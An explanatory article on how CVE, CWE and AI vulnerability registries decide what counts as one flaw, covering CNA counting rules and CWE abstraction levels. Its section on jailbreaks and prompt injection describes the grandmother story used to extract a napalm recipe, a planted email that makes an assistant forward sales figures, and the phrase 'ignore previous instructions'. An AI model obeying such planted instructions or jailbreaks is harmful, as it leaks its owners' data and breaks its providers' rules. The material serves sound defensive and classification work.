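# How CVE, CWE and AI vulnerability registries decide what counts as one flaw

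## Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, attacks and incidents

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of security flaws in software and hardware products. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a companion list of the kinds of mistake that produce such flaws. Security teams, software makers and governments use the two lists to make sure they are talking about the same problem, and many people also use them to count problems. More recently, several groups have built catalogs for artificial intelligence, including MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). These catalogs often record different kinds of things, so their totals cannot be compared.

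### One web form, five terms

Take a hotel booking program with a web form that asks for a surname and looks up the matching booking in a database. The database accepts commands in a language called SQL. The programmer wrote most of the command in advance, and the program pastes in whatever the visitor types. When a visitor types Smith, the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

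The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. An attacker can abuse them by typing `x' OR '1'='1` in place of a name, which turns the command into this:

`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the name early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Because 1 equals 1 for every row, the database returns every guest's booking.

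The *weakness* here is the mistake of building a database command out of text from outside without first making that text harmless. Programmers have made this mistake in many unrelated programs. The *vulnerability* is the flaw in this booking program, say in version 2.3, which the maker can remove in version 2.4 by sending the command and the surname to the database separately. The typed string with the stray quotation marks is the *exploit*. The general method of slipping commands into a field meant for data is the *attack technique*, and it works on any program with the same weakness. If somebody runs the exploit and steals the guest list, that event is the *incident*.

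The counts of weaknesses, vulnerabilities, attacks and incidents are largely independent. An attacker can produce endless new attack strings, for example by writing 2 in place of 1, but the booking program still has one flaw. That flaw may lead to a thousand thefts or to none. Version 2.4 removes this vulnerability, but the weakness remains as common as before in other software. Everyday usage blurs some of these distinctions because "SQL injection" names both the weakness (CWE-89) and the attack technique.

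The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. (Exposing the guest list is a loss of confidentiality. Altered bookings would be a loss of integrity, and a crashed server a loss of availability.) MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A weakness can therefore exist without a vulnerability. If the booking program only ever pasted in numbers it had generated itself, the programmer would have made the same mistake, but no attacker could reach it. The distinction may not always be this clear. MITRE, answering a reader who asked about the difference, calls it "a deep philosophical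 question" before giving a short answer.

### CVE, CWE and the National Vulnerability Database

CVE began in 1999 to give software vulnerabilities shared names. Makers of security tools each kept a database of flaws under their own names, so anyone comparing the output of two tools had to match the entries by hand, according to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). David Mann and Steve Christey Coley proposed a common list, which started as a research project at MITRE, a US non-profit that operates federally funded research centers. The first year produced 321 records, each with an identifier, a brief description and a reference to further information. Records now contain much more, but their purpose is still to let people using different tools be sure they mean the same vulnerability. For example, CVE-2021-44228 identifies the flaw in the Apache Log4j software that the press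 called Log4Shell. Identifiers can serve this purpose even if the flaws they name differ in how much trouble they cause or how much code is faulty.

MITRE still acts as the program's secretariat, and a board with members from government and industry approves the rules. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, funds the program. The US government has been its only funder from the start, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, which calls for other countries to share the cost. The arrangement looked fragile in 2025, when MITRE's contract nearly ended and was saved at the last minute. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defense bill.

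Until 2016 MITRE assigned nearly all the identifiers itself. It could not keep up, so the program handed most of the work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organizations that may assign CVE IDs and publish CVE Records within an agreed scope. Many are software or hardware makers that cover their own products. Others are open-source projects, national response teams, research groups, or companies that run bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). The number of CNAs grew from a few dozen in 2016 to 408 across 40 countries by the end of September 2024. CNAs of last resort, including MITRE, handle flaws outside everyone else's scope, and by 2024 they produced only 16% of the year's records. The CNA with the most fitting scope gets the first opportunity to assign an ID, and the CVE Program notes that this is often the product's supplier. The company that made a mistake therefore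 often decides whether it counts as one vulnerability or several. The program has rules for that decision, and the main test is whether the maker could fix one issue without fixing the other.

CWE is younger than CVE. Kiuwan's *The Common Weakness Enumeration Initiative* dates its beginning to 2005. MITRE runs both lists, and updates CWE three or four times a year with partners from government, industry and universities. CWE is mainly for people who build products. Developers who know which mistakes lead to vulnerabilities can look for them before the product ships, when removing them is easier and much cheaper. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* places these mistakes in architecture and design as well as in code, and the entries range from very general to quite specific.

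A CVE Record typically points to the CWE entry for its underlying mistake. HackenProof, a security company, gives the example of the Log4j flaw, which has one CVE ID and is filed under CWE-917. A CWE number does not identify a particular flaw, because the same type of weakness can occur in any number of products. F5's *What is CWE?* warns the company's customers about this. F5, which makes networking products, publishes some issues that it calls "Security Exposures" with a CWE number for the type of weakness but no CVE ID. Customers then write in quoting the CWE number, which does not show which issue they mean.

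The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), analyzes vulnerabilities after the CNAs have counted them. According to NIST's *CNAs and CVE Counting*, the vetting of a submission first determines how many vulnerabilities it contains and whether they qualify for CVE IDs, and the vulnerabilities go to the NVD only after publication. The NVD has traditionally added a severity score, a machine-readable list of affected products, and the CWE type. It adds this information but keeps the CNAs' count, as do other databases built on CVE IDs, including the European Union's.

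The growing volume of records has strained this system. Submissions to the NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, as Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, and AI tools that search for flaws have increased the numbers further. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernize the database, a request that Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, connected to AI-powered vulnerability research. In September CISA followed with a plan for what it calls a "Quality Era" of better records. Tom Alrich, a specialist Starks interviewed, supported the plan but thought it missed the main problem: a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the software concerned. These identifiers matter because the list's unit is a flaw in a product.

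### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The AI catalogs also have to cover attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two common attacks are often confused with each other.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its training or its provider's rules forbid. In a well-known example, a user who wanted instructions for making napalm told the model about a grandmother who used to read napalm recipes aloud, and asked for a story like hers. A *prompt injection* is an attack in which an application built on a model treats untrusted text as instructions. Suppose an AI assistant reads and sends someone's email. An attacker sends that person a message that says, in effect, "find the latest sales figures and forward them to me", and the assistant does so when it reads the message.

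The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022 and has tried to keep it distinct from jailbreaking ever since. A March 2024 post in his series *Prompt injection* (2025) distinguishes the two by their targets. Jailbreaks attack the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injections attack the applications that developers build on top of it. They also override different instructions. The napalm story overrides the rules of the company that trained the model, and the person typing is the attacker. The email overrides what the assistant's developer and owner wanted, and the owner, who typed nothing wrong, is the victim. The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the application can do. Making a translation program talk like a pirate harms nobody, but taking over an assistant with access to private files could cause harm.

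By Willison's test, an attack is not prompt injection if nothing joins trusted text to untrusted text. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection because, as in the booking form, a developer's instructions and a stranger's text end up in one string. The booking program's developer can fix the flaw by sending the command and the surname through separate channels, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text. Developers do mark which parts come from them and which from the user, but Willison (2026) reports research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell confirming that models cannot reliably keep the two apart.

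In practice, jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in text that the developer places before the user's message. A user whose message overrides those rules has jailbroken the model by prompt injection. Strings that researchers designed for jailbreaking can also get past defenses against prompt injection, particularly those that use another AI model to detect attacks.

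Specialists do not agree on the boundaries either. When the researcher Riley Goodside presented a new attack using invisible text, another well-known jailbreaker publicly questioned whether it was prompt injection at all. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes a change of mind after the exchange that followed. In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection as attackers hiding malicious instructions in websites, emails and other sources. That description covers the email to the assistant but seems to leave out a user typing "ignore previous instructions" into a translation program, which Willison treats as a textbook case.

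A further difficulty, and probably the more serious one for counting, is that people use different terms for prompt injection. In his 2024 post, Willison calls it a "class of attacks" and later a category of exploits. In an interview from November 2023, it is "a security vulnerability". This is normal in ordinary speech, and people talk about SQL injection in the same way. But a registry treats attacks, exploits and vulnerabilities as different things, and it has to pick one to give prompt injection a number.

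### Three flaws or three hundred

Suppose a tester checks a company's 40 web programs and finds 300 form fields that mishandle what visitors type. In some, the text ends up in a database command. In others, it ends up in a page that other visitors load, and in the rest it becomes part of the name of a file that the server opens. The tester can truthfully report 300 flaws by counting fields, or three by counting kinds of mistake. Counting each kind once per program would give a figure in between, up to 120. The number of incidents may well be zero, since possibly nobody has exploited any of the fields. If the company announced 300 flaws last year and announces three this year, it may have fixed all but three fields, or it may have fixed none and switched to counting kinds of mistake.

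Public totals can be misread in the same way. More than 67,000 CVE Records had appeared in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cited a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. The count had passed 100,000 by November 18, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). These totals count vulnerabilities in products. Sorting the same records by weakness would produce a far shorter list, and a reader who saw only that list might conclude that little had happened.

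It is unclear how to count the flaws behind jailbreaks. If testers collect 300 prompts that each get a napalm recipe out of the same model, those prompts could be 300 exploits of one vulnerability, 300 separate vulnerabilities, or 300 examples of one weakness that every language model shares. The booking form has one vulnerability because its maker can change one line of code and stop every string with a stray quotation mark from working. A language model has no equivalent line to change, so its flaws can't be counted this way.

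## What CVE counts as one vulnerability

The booking form is easy to count because it has one faulty line of code. Most reports are harder. A researcher may report several bugs that depend on one another, or that are in code the company took from somebody else, and the CNA has to decide how many CVE IDs to assign. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's CNA Operational Rules, which took effect on August 25, 2026, explains how to decide. In these rules, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice, and many of the counting rules use "should". The rules have been renumbered over the years, so older articles cite different numbers for the same rules.

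### The definition

The current definition begins with "an instance", so a kind of mistake, such as SQL injection in general, can't have a CVE ID. The next words, "of one or more weaknesses", allow several mistakes to make up a single vulnerability. A CVE Record may list more than one type or cause (5.1.7), so counting the CWE types in a report doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, a decision tree from 2018, describes a program that sets the wrong permissions on a file, gives the file a guessable name, and leaves a short gap between checking the file and using it. Each fault may be harmless alone, but together they let an attacker plant a link that sends the program to a different file.

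The flaw has to be "in a Product". A CVE Record must name at least one product (5.1.3), and CNAs should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available (4.2.10), so a program that a hotel wrote only for its own use should not get one. In 2018, MITRE also told CNAs not to assign an ID if a flaw existed only in a hosted service or on one website. The current rules allow IDs for hosted services and provide a tag for records in which every known product is a fully hosted service (5.1.11.1).

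An attacker must also be able to exploit the flaw and do harm. CNAs should not count conditions with no security impact (4.1.2) or the mere possibility of flooding a server with traffic, although they may count the lack of a common defense against flooding (4.1.5). They should usually not count a way around an inherently imperfect detection technique (4.1.6), a rule that is relevant to jailbreaks.

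The definition also describes a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Whether a physical attack counts can depend on that policy. A thief who takes a laptop apart to get at its memory generally has not exploited a vulnerability (4.1.4). But if the laptop is supposed to delete its owner's data after several failed logins, and the thief finds a way to prevent the deletion, the CNA should count a vulnerability (4.1.4.1). The maker created a policy by building in that defense, and the thief violated it. Insecure default settings should also count (4.1.3), even though the code may do what the programmer intended.

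It isn't clear whether the part after the semicolon restates the part before it or offers a second way to qualify. The CVE Program's 2021 *Terminology* page lacked the second part and defined a vulnerability as a flaw resulting from a weakness. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree (4.1.1).

The definition doesn't determine how many vulnerabilities a report contains, because it includes no rule for separating one instance from another.

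### From bugs to CVE IDs

CNAs separate vulnerabilities mainly by asking whether they are Independently Fixable. They should consider this when deciding whether separate vulnerabilities exist (4.1.9), and should assign different CVE IDs to Independently Fixable vulnerabilities (4.2.11). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) define a vulnerability as independently fixable if it can be fixed without fixing any other vulnerability in the report.

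Suppose the booking program also has a field for email addresses, and the attacker's stray quotation mark works there as well. If each field has its own code for building the database command, the maker can fix one without fixing the other, so there are two vulnerabilities. If both fields use the same routine to build the command, fixing that routine fixes both, so there is only one. An attacker would see no difference between the two cases. In 2020 the CVE Program forbade CNAs to give one ID to several independently fixable vulnerabilities, but it now only recommends separate IDs.

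Some bugs do damage only in combination. Suppose a program multiplies a photo's width by its height to work out how much memory the photo needs. If the photo is enormous, the result is too large for the space that holds it and wraps around to a small number (an integer overflow). The program then reserves too little memory and writes the photo past the end of it (a buffer overflow). If the buffer overflow happens only when the integer overflow does, the CNA should treat them as one vulnerability (4.1.10). It must not give separate IDs to vulnerabilities that are fully interdependent (4.2.15). The fixability test might not have settled this case, since a programmer could add a check just before the write without fixing the multiplication. But the multiplication would then have no security impact, so it shouldn't count as a vulnerability anyway.

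Shared code is an exception to the fixability test. When several products contain the same faulty library, each maker may have to ship its own fix, but the CNA must still assign only one ID for all the products (4.2.13). If the products have the same kind of bug in code they don't share, each should get its own ID. A maker that updates its copy of a library has not found a new vulnerability, and its advisory should cite the library's ID (4.1.11). Sharing can be hard to trace, though. In the CVE Editorial Board's *Re* (2016), an email thread about drafts of the counting rules, Kurt Seifried of Red Hat asked for a better treatment of embedded code because bits of common libraries such as libxml and gzip turn up everywhere.

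A flaw can also come from a specification, the document that describes how programs should do something, such as exchange web pages. Programmers who follow the same specification may all introduce the same flaw, even if they share no code. The number of IDs depends on whether the specification can be used securely (4.2.14). If it can, the programmers who used it insecurely made their own mistakes, and the CNA must assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation. If it can't, the fault is in the specification, and the CNA must assign a single ID.

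The same rule covers products that use another product's functions. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method*, a 2016 draft that the institute HSSEDI wrote for the Department of Homeland Security, discusses strcpy, a function that copies text from one place in memory to another. Many programmers know that strcpy is dangerous if the text is too long, and they are expected to check its length first. Because strcpy can be used safely, each program that skips the check has its own vulnerability.

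It can be hard to tell whether a secure way exists. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), a blog post from a company that sells code-scanning tools, compares two flaws connected with HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. Rapid Reset affected many products but received one ID, for the protocol, while CONTINUATION Flood received dozens, all for individual products. According to Semgrep, neither flaw affected every use of HTTP/2 and neither had a single fix. If that is right, a secure way of using the protocol existed in both cases, and Rapid Reset should also have had dozens of IDs under the rule then in force, which had the same branches as today's. Semgrep blames the term "Independently Fixable", which it finds too vague to be useful, but in this example "secure way" seems to be the bigger problem.

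Some fixes are incomplete. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005) describes a program that lets an attacker reach private files by typing `../`, which means "go up one folder". Version 2.0 fixes this but still accepts `....//`. A filter that deletes `../` once from the middle of that string leaves `../` behind. In 2005 the two flaws got separate IDs because they affected different versions, and a decision tree from the CVE Program (2014) also told CNAs to assign a separate ID to the flaw left by an incomplete fix. Today the CNA may treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability, and it may use a new ID or the existing one (4.2.8).

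The count can change after publication. A CNA may merge IDs that turn out to be for the same vulnerability, and must then reject the redundant ones, taking into account how long each ID has been public and how widely people use it (4.5.3.8). It may also split an ID and publish new records for the extra vulnerabilities (4.5.3.9). The CVE Program had a more detailed procedure in 2020. In a merger, it kept the most commonly cited ID. Ties went to the ID used by the most authoritative source, then to the one that had been public longest, and finally to the one with the lowest number. In a split, the old ID stayed with the vulnerability that people most often associated with it. Rejected entries remained in the list so that anyone who found an old ID could see what had happened to it.

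### Counting under uncertainty

CNAs often have to count vulnerabilities with little information. In 2016 the CVE team's rule of thumb was to spend five minutes looking for each missing piece of information, according to HSSEDI. The rules therefore include defaults for cases of doubt, but these defaults don't all favor the same result.

A CNA that can't tell whether two issues are Independently Fixable should assign a single ID (4.2.12). It should assign several if it can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code (4.2.13) or whether a specification can be used securely (4.2.14). Uncertainty within one product therefore lowers the count, while uncertainty about how products are related raises it. For example, if a researcher without access to source code finds ten similar crashes in one program, the CNA may well assign one ID, but if the researcher finds one such crash in each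 of ten programs, the CNA may assign ten.

HSSEDI argued for treating products separately because flaws and their solutions tend to differ from product to product, and because research into shared code was delaying the assignment of IDs. It estimated that the CVE team would miss about six shared-code relationships a year if it stopped investigating them. Some users would then not learn that their product was vulnerable, and others would spend time on a flaw they had already dealt with under another ID, but HSSEDI considered the risk low.

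A CNA may also be unsure whether to assign an ID at all. If it still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should err on the side of assignment, because people can then at least identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue (4.4.3). This is compatible with the default for fixability. If a CNA is unsure whether ten crashes in one program are vulnerabilities, and also whether they can be fixed independently, it can assign one ID for all ten.

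The defaults still leave a lot to the CNA. Rule 4.4 lists decisions that call for judgment, including how many vulnerabilities there are and how to interpret Independently Fixable. A CNA should consult others about unusual cases (4.4.2) and explain complicated decisions where an explanation would help (4.1.14). (Rule 4.2.9 still refers to rule 4.1.15, which disappeared in the latest renumbering.) Anyone who disagrees can dispute the result (4.6.1).

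CNAs interpret the test differently. In the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *cve criteria*, an issue is independently fixable if a change in the affected product can deal with it, without depending on anything outside. That helps a CNA decide whether the product is at fault, but not whether ten bugs should get one ID or ten. VulDB, a vulnerability database, has its own merging criteria and treats similar arguments of the same feature as one entry. Under that policy, the surname and email fields of a single search form might well count once, even if separate code handles them.

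### Twelve bugs in three products

Suppose a company is a CNA and sells three programs to hotels, called Booking, Restaurant and Spa. A researcher reports twelve bugs to the company, which goes through them as follows.

| Bugs | What the researcher found | Rule | CVE IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Three fields in Booking allow SQL injection, apparently each through its own code | 4.2.11 | 3 |
| 4–5 | Restaurant has an integer overflow and a buffer overflow that occurs only because of it | 4.2.15 | 1 |
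| 6–8 | All three programs crash on a damaged image because they contain the same faulty image library | 4.2.13 | 1 |
| 9–11 | All three programs accept forged login tokens; three teams wrote the login code separately, from one specification | 4.2.14 | 3 |
| 12 | Spa still exposes private files after an incomplete fix | 4.2.8 | 1 |
| | **Total** | | **9** |

Bugs 9 to 11 involve login tokens, which are short messages that show who a user is, normally with a digital signature that makes them hard to forge. The specification in this example permits unsigned tokens but also allows a program to refuse them. The specification can therefore be used securely, and each of the three teams failed to do so.

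The company could have reused the original flaw's ID for bug 12, which would have reduced the number of new IDs from nine to eight. It chooses a new ID so that customers who installed the first repair can see that they need another. If the supplier of the image library is a CNA, that supplier, rather than the company, gets the first opportunity to assign the ID for bugs 6 to 8 (4.2.16.6).

A month later, the company's engineers discover that the fields in bugs 1 and 2 pass their text through the same routine. Fixing the routine fixes both bugs, so the company merges the two IDs and rejects the one that fewer people have cited, which leaves eight IDs. If the company had been unsure about all three fields at the start, it should have given them one ID, for a total of seven. The engineers' discovery would then have led it to split off bug 3, which would also have brought the total to eight.

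If the specification instead required every program to accept unsigned tokens, nobody could follow it securely. Bugs 9 to 11 would then have to share a single ID, and the final count would fall from eight to six. The code in the three programs and the danger to the hotels' guests would not change.

### From type and version to fixability

The fixability test in some ways returns to CVE's first approach. *CONTENT DECISION* (Steve, 1999), an email to the CVE Editorial Board, listed the counting rules then under discussion. One of them, "Different Line of Code, Different Vulnerability", separated flaws in the same program if they needed different changes to the source code. Under another, CVE would combine flaws into a single higher-level vulnerability if they were too numerous to enumerate and would swell the list.

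Counting by lines of code didn't work well. Christey (2013), in *CVE abstraction choices and the Linux kernel*, recalled that for the first couple of years the CVE team tried to give each vulnerability its own ID, but often didn't have enough information to know how many there were. The team would settle on a number, and two weeks later new details would suggest a different one.

According to MITRE's *CVE Content Decisions Overview*, the team settled on rules that needed less information in early 2001. Analysts split flaws of different types, such as a buffer overflow and an SQL injection, into separate IDs. They also split flaws of the same type if one affected a version of the product that the other did not. Flaws of the same type that affected the same versions shared an ID. For example, CVE-2004-0737 covered eleven parameters of the search page in the program Php-Nuke, all of which let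 an attacker insert a script.

MITRE knew that other methods were reasonable. Its 2005 guidance works through an example of five bugs in one program. Version 1.0 has buffer overflows in parameters X and Y and an SQL injection in X. Version 2.0 has an SQL injection in Y and a buffer overflow in Z. An analyst could assign one ID to all five because they came in one report, two by splitting on type alone or version alone, three by splitting on parameter, or five by counting every bug. CVE split by both type and version, which gave four IDs because only the two overflows in version 1.0 matched on both.

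By 2013 some open-source developers were unhappy with how CVE merged bugs. Mathias Krause had reported about 20 information leaks in the Linux kernel, which together received one ID. Petr Matousek objected that one was too few. Christey replied that CVE served people with different needs. A system administrator who installs one kernel update may want one ID for everything in it, while developers want an ID for each bug. CVE's counting fell somewhere in between, so it rarely suited anyone perfectly. Christey was willing to consider a proposal to assign one ID per kernel subsystem, which would have produced about eleven IDs.

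The March 2016 draft by HSSEDI proposed replacing vulnerability type with independent fixability, partly because people in security had never agreed on whether to define a type by a flaw's cause, its effect or the method of attack. Working out the exact type also took research that many of them were unwilling to do. HSSEDI considered merging flaws by type outdated as well. When programmers knew little about security, it seemed natural to merge many buffer overflows, because the programmer had made one conceptual mistake in not expecting long input. By 2016 specialists no longer saw buffer overflows so simply. HSSEDI expected the change to cut processing time by about 10% but leave records with less technical detail.

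The proposal fitted a wider aim of issuing IDs faster. Art (2016), commenting on the draft, agreed that CVE had to assign IDs more freely to keep up, but predicted that it would later merge, split and reject more of them. In July, Chris Coffin of the CVE team told the CVE Editorial Board that independent fixability seemed to make many of the older counting decisions obsolete. Coffin added that an earlier draft had not dealt well with cases where the answer was "no" or "not sure". Seifried pointed out another gap, which is that the only possible fix for a flaw built into a protocol may be to remove the feature.

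The earliest edition listed in VulDB's *CNA Rules* took effect in September 2016, and the decision tree that MITRE published in January 2018 starts with whether a bug can be fixed independently. Changes to the rules must not apply retroactively (2.1.5), so the eleven Php-Nuke parameters still share one ID, while newer records may cover one parameter each. Jericho (2017) had already complained in *2017 end of year reports based on cve data* that finer splitting would mislead anyone comparing counts from different years.

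### Does the count depend on the patch?

The main objection to the fixability test is that it seems to let whoever writes the patch decide the count. The maker of Booking could repair three fields one at a time or install a single filter that cleans all incoming text. If each repair counted as one vulnerability, choosing the filter would turn three vulnerabilities into one. Some organizations do count this way. MITRE noted in 2005 that software makers' advisories often had one identifier per patch, even when the patch fixed several types of flaw.

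Under Rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign IDs to vulnerabilities, not to fixes, whether or not a fix is available. A CNA can therefore count the three fields before anyone has written a patch, and it has no reason to change the count if the maker later chooses a filter. MITRE said in 2018 that bugs are independently fixable if the vendor could fix them separately, even if it does not. Three fields with separate faulty code are three vulnerabilities, whichever repair the maker chooses.

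That answers the objection about the actual patch, but possible patches raise another problem, because a programmer can nearly always think of a separate repair. In the earlier example, the surname and email fields pass their text to one faulty routine. The maker could clean the surname before it reaches the routine and do nothing about the email address, which would make only the surname field safe. On a literal reading of the 2020 definition, the two fields are therefore independently fixable, and there are two vulnerabilities where there seemed to be one.

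A sensible CNA would probably count one vulnerability here, because changing the routine is the repair that removes the mistake itself. But the CVE Program has no rule for choosing that repair over the other possible ones, and it leaves the interpretation of Independently Fixable to the CNA's judgment. An outside researcher who wants to dispute the count often can't see how the routine works, although a CNA that is also the supplier can.

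## What CWE counts as one weakness

CWE has to decide when two mistakes are of the same kind. The fixability test can't settle this, because nobody can fix a kind of mistake in one place. The answer depends on how specifically CWE defines each kind. The programmer of the booking form let a visitor's text act as a database command, and another programmer might let it act as program code. Those are either two kinds of mistake (SQL injection and code injection) or one (injection), and CWE has entries for all three. Its entries therefore overlap by design, so counting them doesn't give the number of separate kinds of mistake.

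### Pillars, classes, bases and variants

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* sorts weaknesses into four abstraction levels, which differ in how many of five dimensions an entry typically specifies. The *behavior* is what the product does, such as storing or using something. The *resource* is what the product acts on, such as memory or a file. A *property* is a characteristic that matters for security, such as whether an outsider controls the resource. The other two dimensions are the *technology* and the programming *language*. The figure for pillars in this table comes from MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance*, a short list of terms.

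| Level | Dimensions it usually specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | One or two, in very general terms | CWE-707, Improper Neutralization |
| Class | One or two, from behavior, property and resource | CWE-74, Injection |
| Base | Two or three | CWE-94, Code Injection |
| Variant | Three to five | CWE-95, Eval Injection |

The four examples form one branch, with eval injection at the bottom. In Python and several other languages, `eval` is a function that runs a piece of text as program code. MITRE's *CWE-95* describes a short Python script that asks for a list of numbers and adds them up. The script uses `eval` to turn the typed text into a list, so if a user types a command that deletes files, the script runs it.

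Code Injection covers that mistake and others in which outside text becomes part of a program, with or without `eval`. Injection is broader and covers any text containing characters that have a special meaning for the component that receives it. This includes the flaw in the booking form, which has its own base-level entry, CWE-89. At the top, Improper Neutralization covers any failure to make data safe before passing it on.

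The ranges in the table overlap. An entry that specifies two dimensions could be a class or a base, and one that specifies three could be a base or a variant. A base should also be detailed enough to suggest specific ways to detect and prevent the mistake, and deciding whether it is takes judgment. MITRE has reclassified many entries. The 2020 change report for version 4.0 of the list shows that MITRE changed code injection from a class to a base, changed eval injection from a base to a variant, and moved 18 bases up to class. Reclassification can therefore change a count of bases even if nobody writes new software.

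The list also divides some weaknesses much more finely than others. It has 16 variants of path traversal (tricking a program into opening a file outside the permitted folder), mostly for different ways of writing the path. In the earlier example, the `../` trick is CWE-24, and the `....//` that survived an incomplete fix is CWE-34. The list doesn't divide SQL injection by attack string, so the booking form's flaw is CWE-89 whatever the attacker types.

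### Categories and views

Many CWE numbers don't refer to weaknesses. Version 4.20, released on April 30, 2026, has 1,450 entries, of which 944 are weaknesses, 387 are categories and 55 are views. The other 64 appear to be deprecated entries, which MITRE has withdrawn but keeps under their old numbers.

A category is a set of entries with something in common. For example, CWE-725 groups weaknesses under a cross-site scripting heading from OWASP, which publishes lists of security risks. Cross-site scripting means getting a website to run an attacker's script in other visitors' browsers, and the weakness itself is CWE-79. A pillar such as Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682) can look a lot like a category, but it describes a mistake. MITRE explains in its notes to a withdrawn category that categories are informal groupings for browsing the list and combining data.

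One weakness can belong to many categories. Eval injection is in nine, four of which correspond to different editions of OWASP's Top Ten for web applications. Adding up the sizes of all the categories would count it nine times.

A view is a selection of entries arranged for a particular audience or purpose. View-1000, for researchers, arranges every weakness under ten pillars. View-1400 arranges the same weaknesses under 22 categories, so the number of main kinds of weakness depends on the view. View-1003 contains only about 130 weaknesses that are common in the NVD.

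The list can also grow without describing many new mistakes. One 2025 release of MITRE's list had 1,432 entries, of which 943 were weaknesses. By version 4.20, the list had 18 more entries but only one more weakness. In 4.20 itself, MITRE added only a view for AI-related weaknesses and two categories to go with it.

Version 5.0 followed on October 28, 2026, with 956 weaknesses and 1,477 entries, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). MITRE reports adding 16 weaknesses and deprecating three, which should give 957, so one of the figures seems to be off by one. The new data format, Schema 8.0, renames categories "groupings" because people kept confusing categories with classes. Editors can now record which dimensions an entry specifies, note how a child differs from its parent, and mark two weaknesses as overlapping. Because these changes can break existing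 tools, MITRE released the same update in the old format as version 4.21.

People use only part of the CWE list. *Multi-Class vs. Multi-Label BERT for CVE-to-CWE Mapping* (Kelm, Bockermann and Frochte, 2026) found 664 CWE types in 249,867 CVE Records from 1999 to 2024. Only 83 of those types had at least 100 records each.

### Chains and composites

Some vulnerabilities involve several weaknesses. In a *chain*, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. The photo program in the previous section has a chain, because its integer overflow (CWE-190) leads to its buffer overflow (CWE-120). MITRE calls the integer overflow the primary weakness and the buffer overflow the resultant one. The combination is so common that it has its own number, CWE-680, which makes it a *named chain*. (One passage in the glossary gives the number as 691, apparently by mistake, since CWE-691 is a pillar.)

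In a *composite*, all the weaknesses must be present at the same time, and removing any one eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. MITRE's standard example is Symlink Following (CWE-61), which closely resembles the case in the previous section, where a file program followed an attacker's link to the wrong file. The components of CWE-61 include insecure permissions (CWE-732), predictability (CWE-340) and a race condition (CWE-362), here the gap between checking the file and using it.

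Under the CVE rules, the photo program and the file program each have one vulnerability. The number of weaknesses is less certain. One analyst might record CWE-190 and CWE-120 for the photo program, while another might record the same two mistakes as CWE-680 alone.

### Root-cause mapping

MITRE uses the term root-cause mapping for choosing the CWE entry for a CVE Record. The mapping can be difficult because CVE descriptions often focus on what an attacker needs and gains. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* classifies "unauthenticated remote attacker" as a prerequisite, "execute malicious code" as an impact, and "missing authentication" as a weakness.

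Together with MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Quick Tips*, the guidance suggests roughly this procedure, applied here to the Python script:

1. Describe the mistake without its effects. The script passes typed text to `eval` unchecked. The deleted files are a consequence.
2. Search CWE for words such as "eval" or "code injection", and ignore any categories in the results.
3. Read the description of the likeliest entry, then look at its parents and children in case one of them fits better.
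4. Check the entry's level, its mapping label and the notes on how to use it.
5. Ask a colleague with somewhat different skills to check the choice.

Analysts should choose a base or variant whenever they can. The label "injection" shows the script's maker only that some text has ended up in the wrong place, whereas "eval injection" identifies a function the programmers could stop using. A class is acceptable if no base or variant is accurate, but a pillar is rarely useful. According to the notes for CWE-95, however, analysts should not force a vulnerability into a lower-level entry just to follow this preference.

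The mapping labels have four values. *Allowed* means an analyst may use the entry for real vulnerabilities, and a second form of this label means the analyst should review the notes carefully first. *Discouraged* means the analyst should not use the entry, usually because a more precise one exists. Uncontrolled Resource Consumption (CWE-400), the glossary's example of a class, has this label. *Prohibited* means the analyst must not use the entry. MITRE gives this label to categories and to some genuine weaknesses, such as Incomplete Documentation of Program Execution (CWE-1112), which is still mapped to two vulnerabilities.

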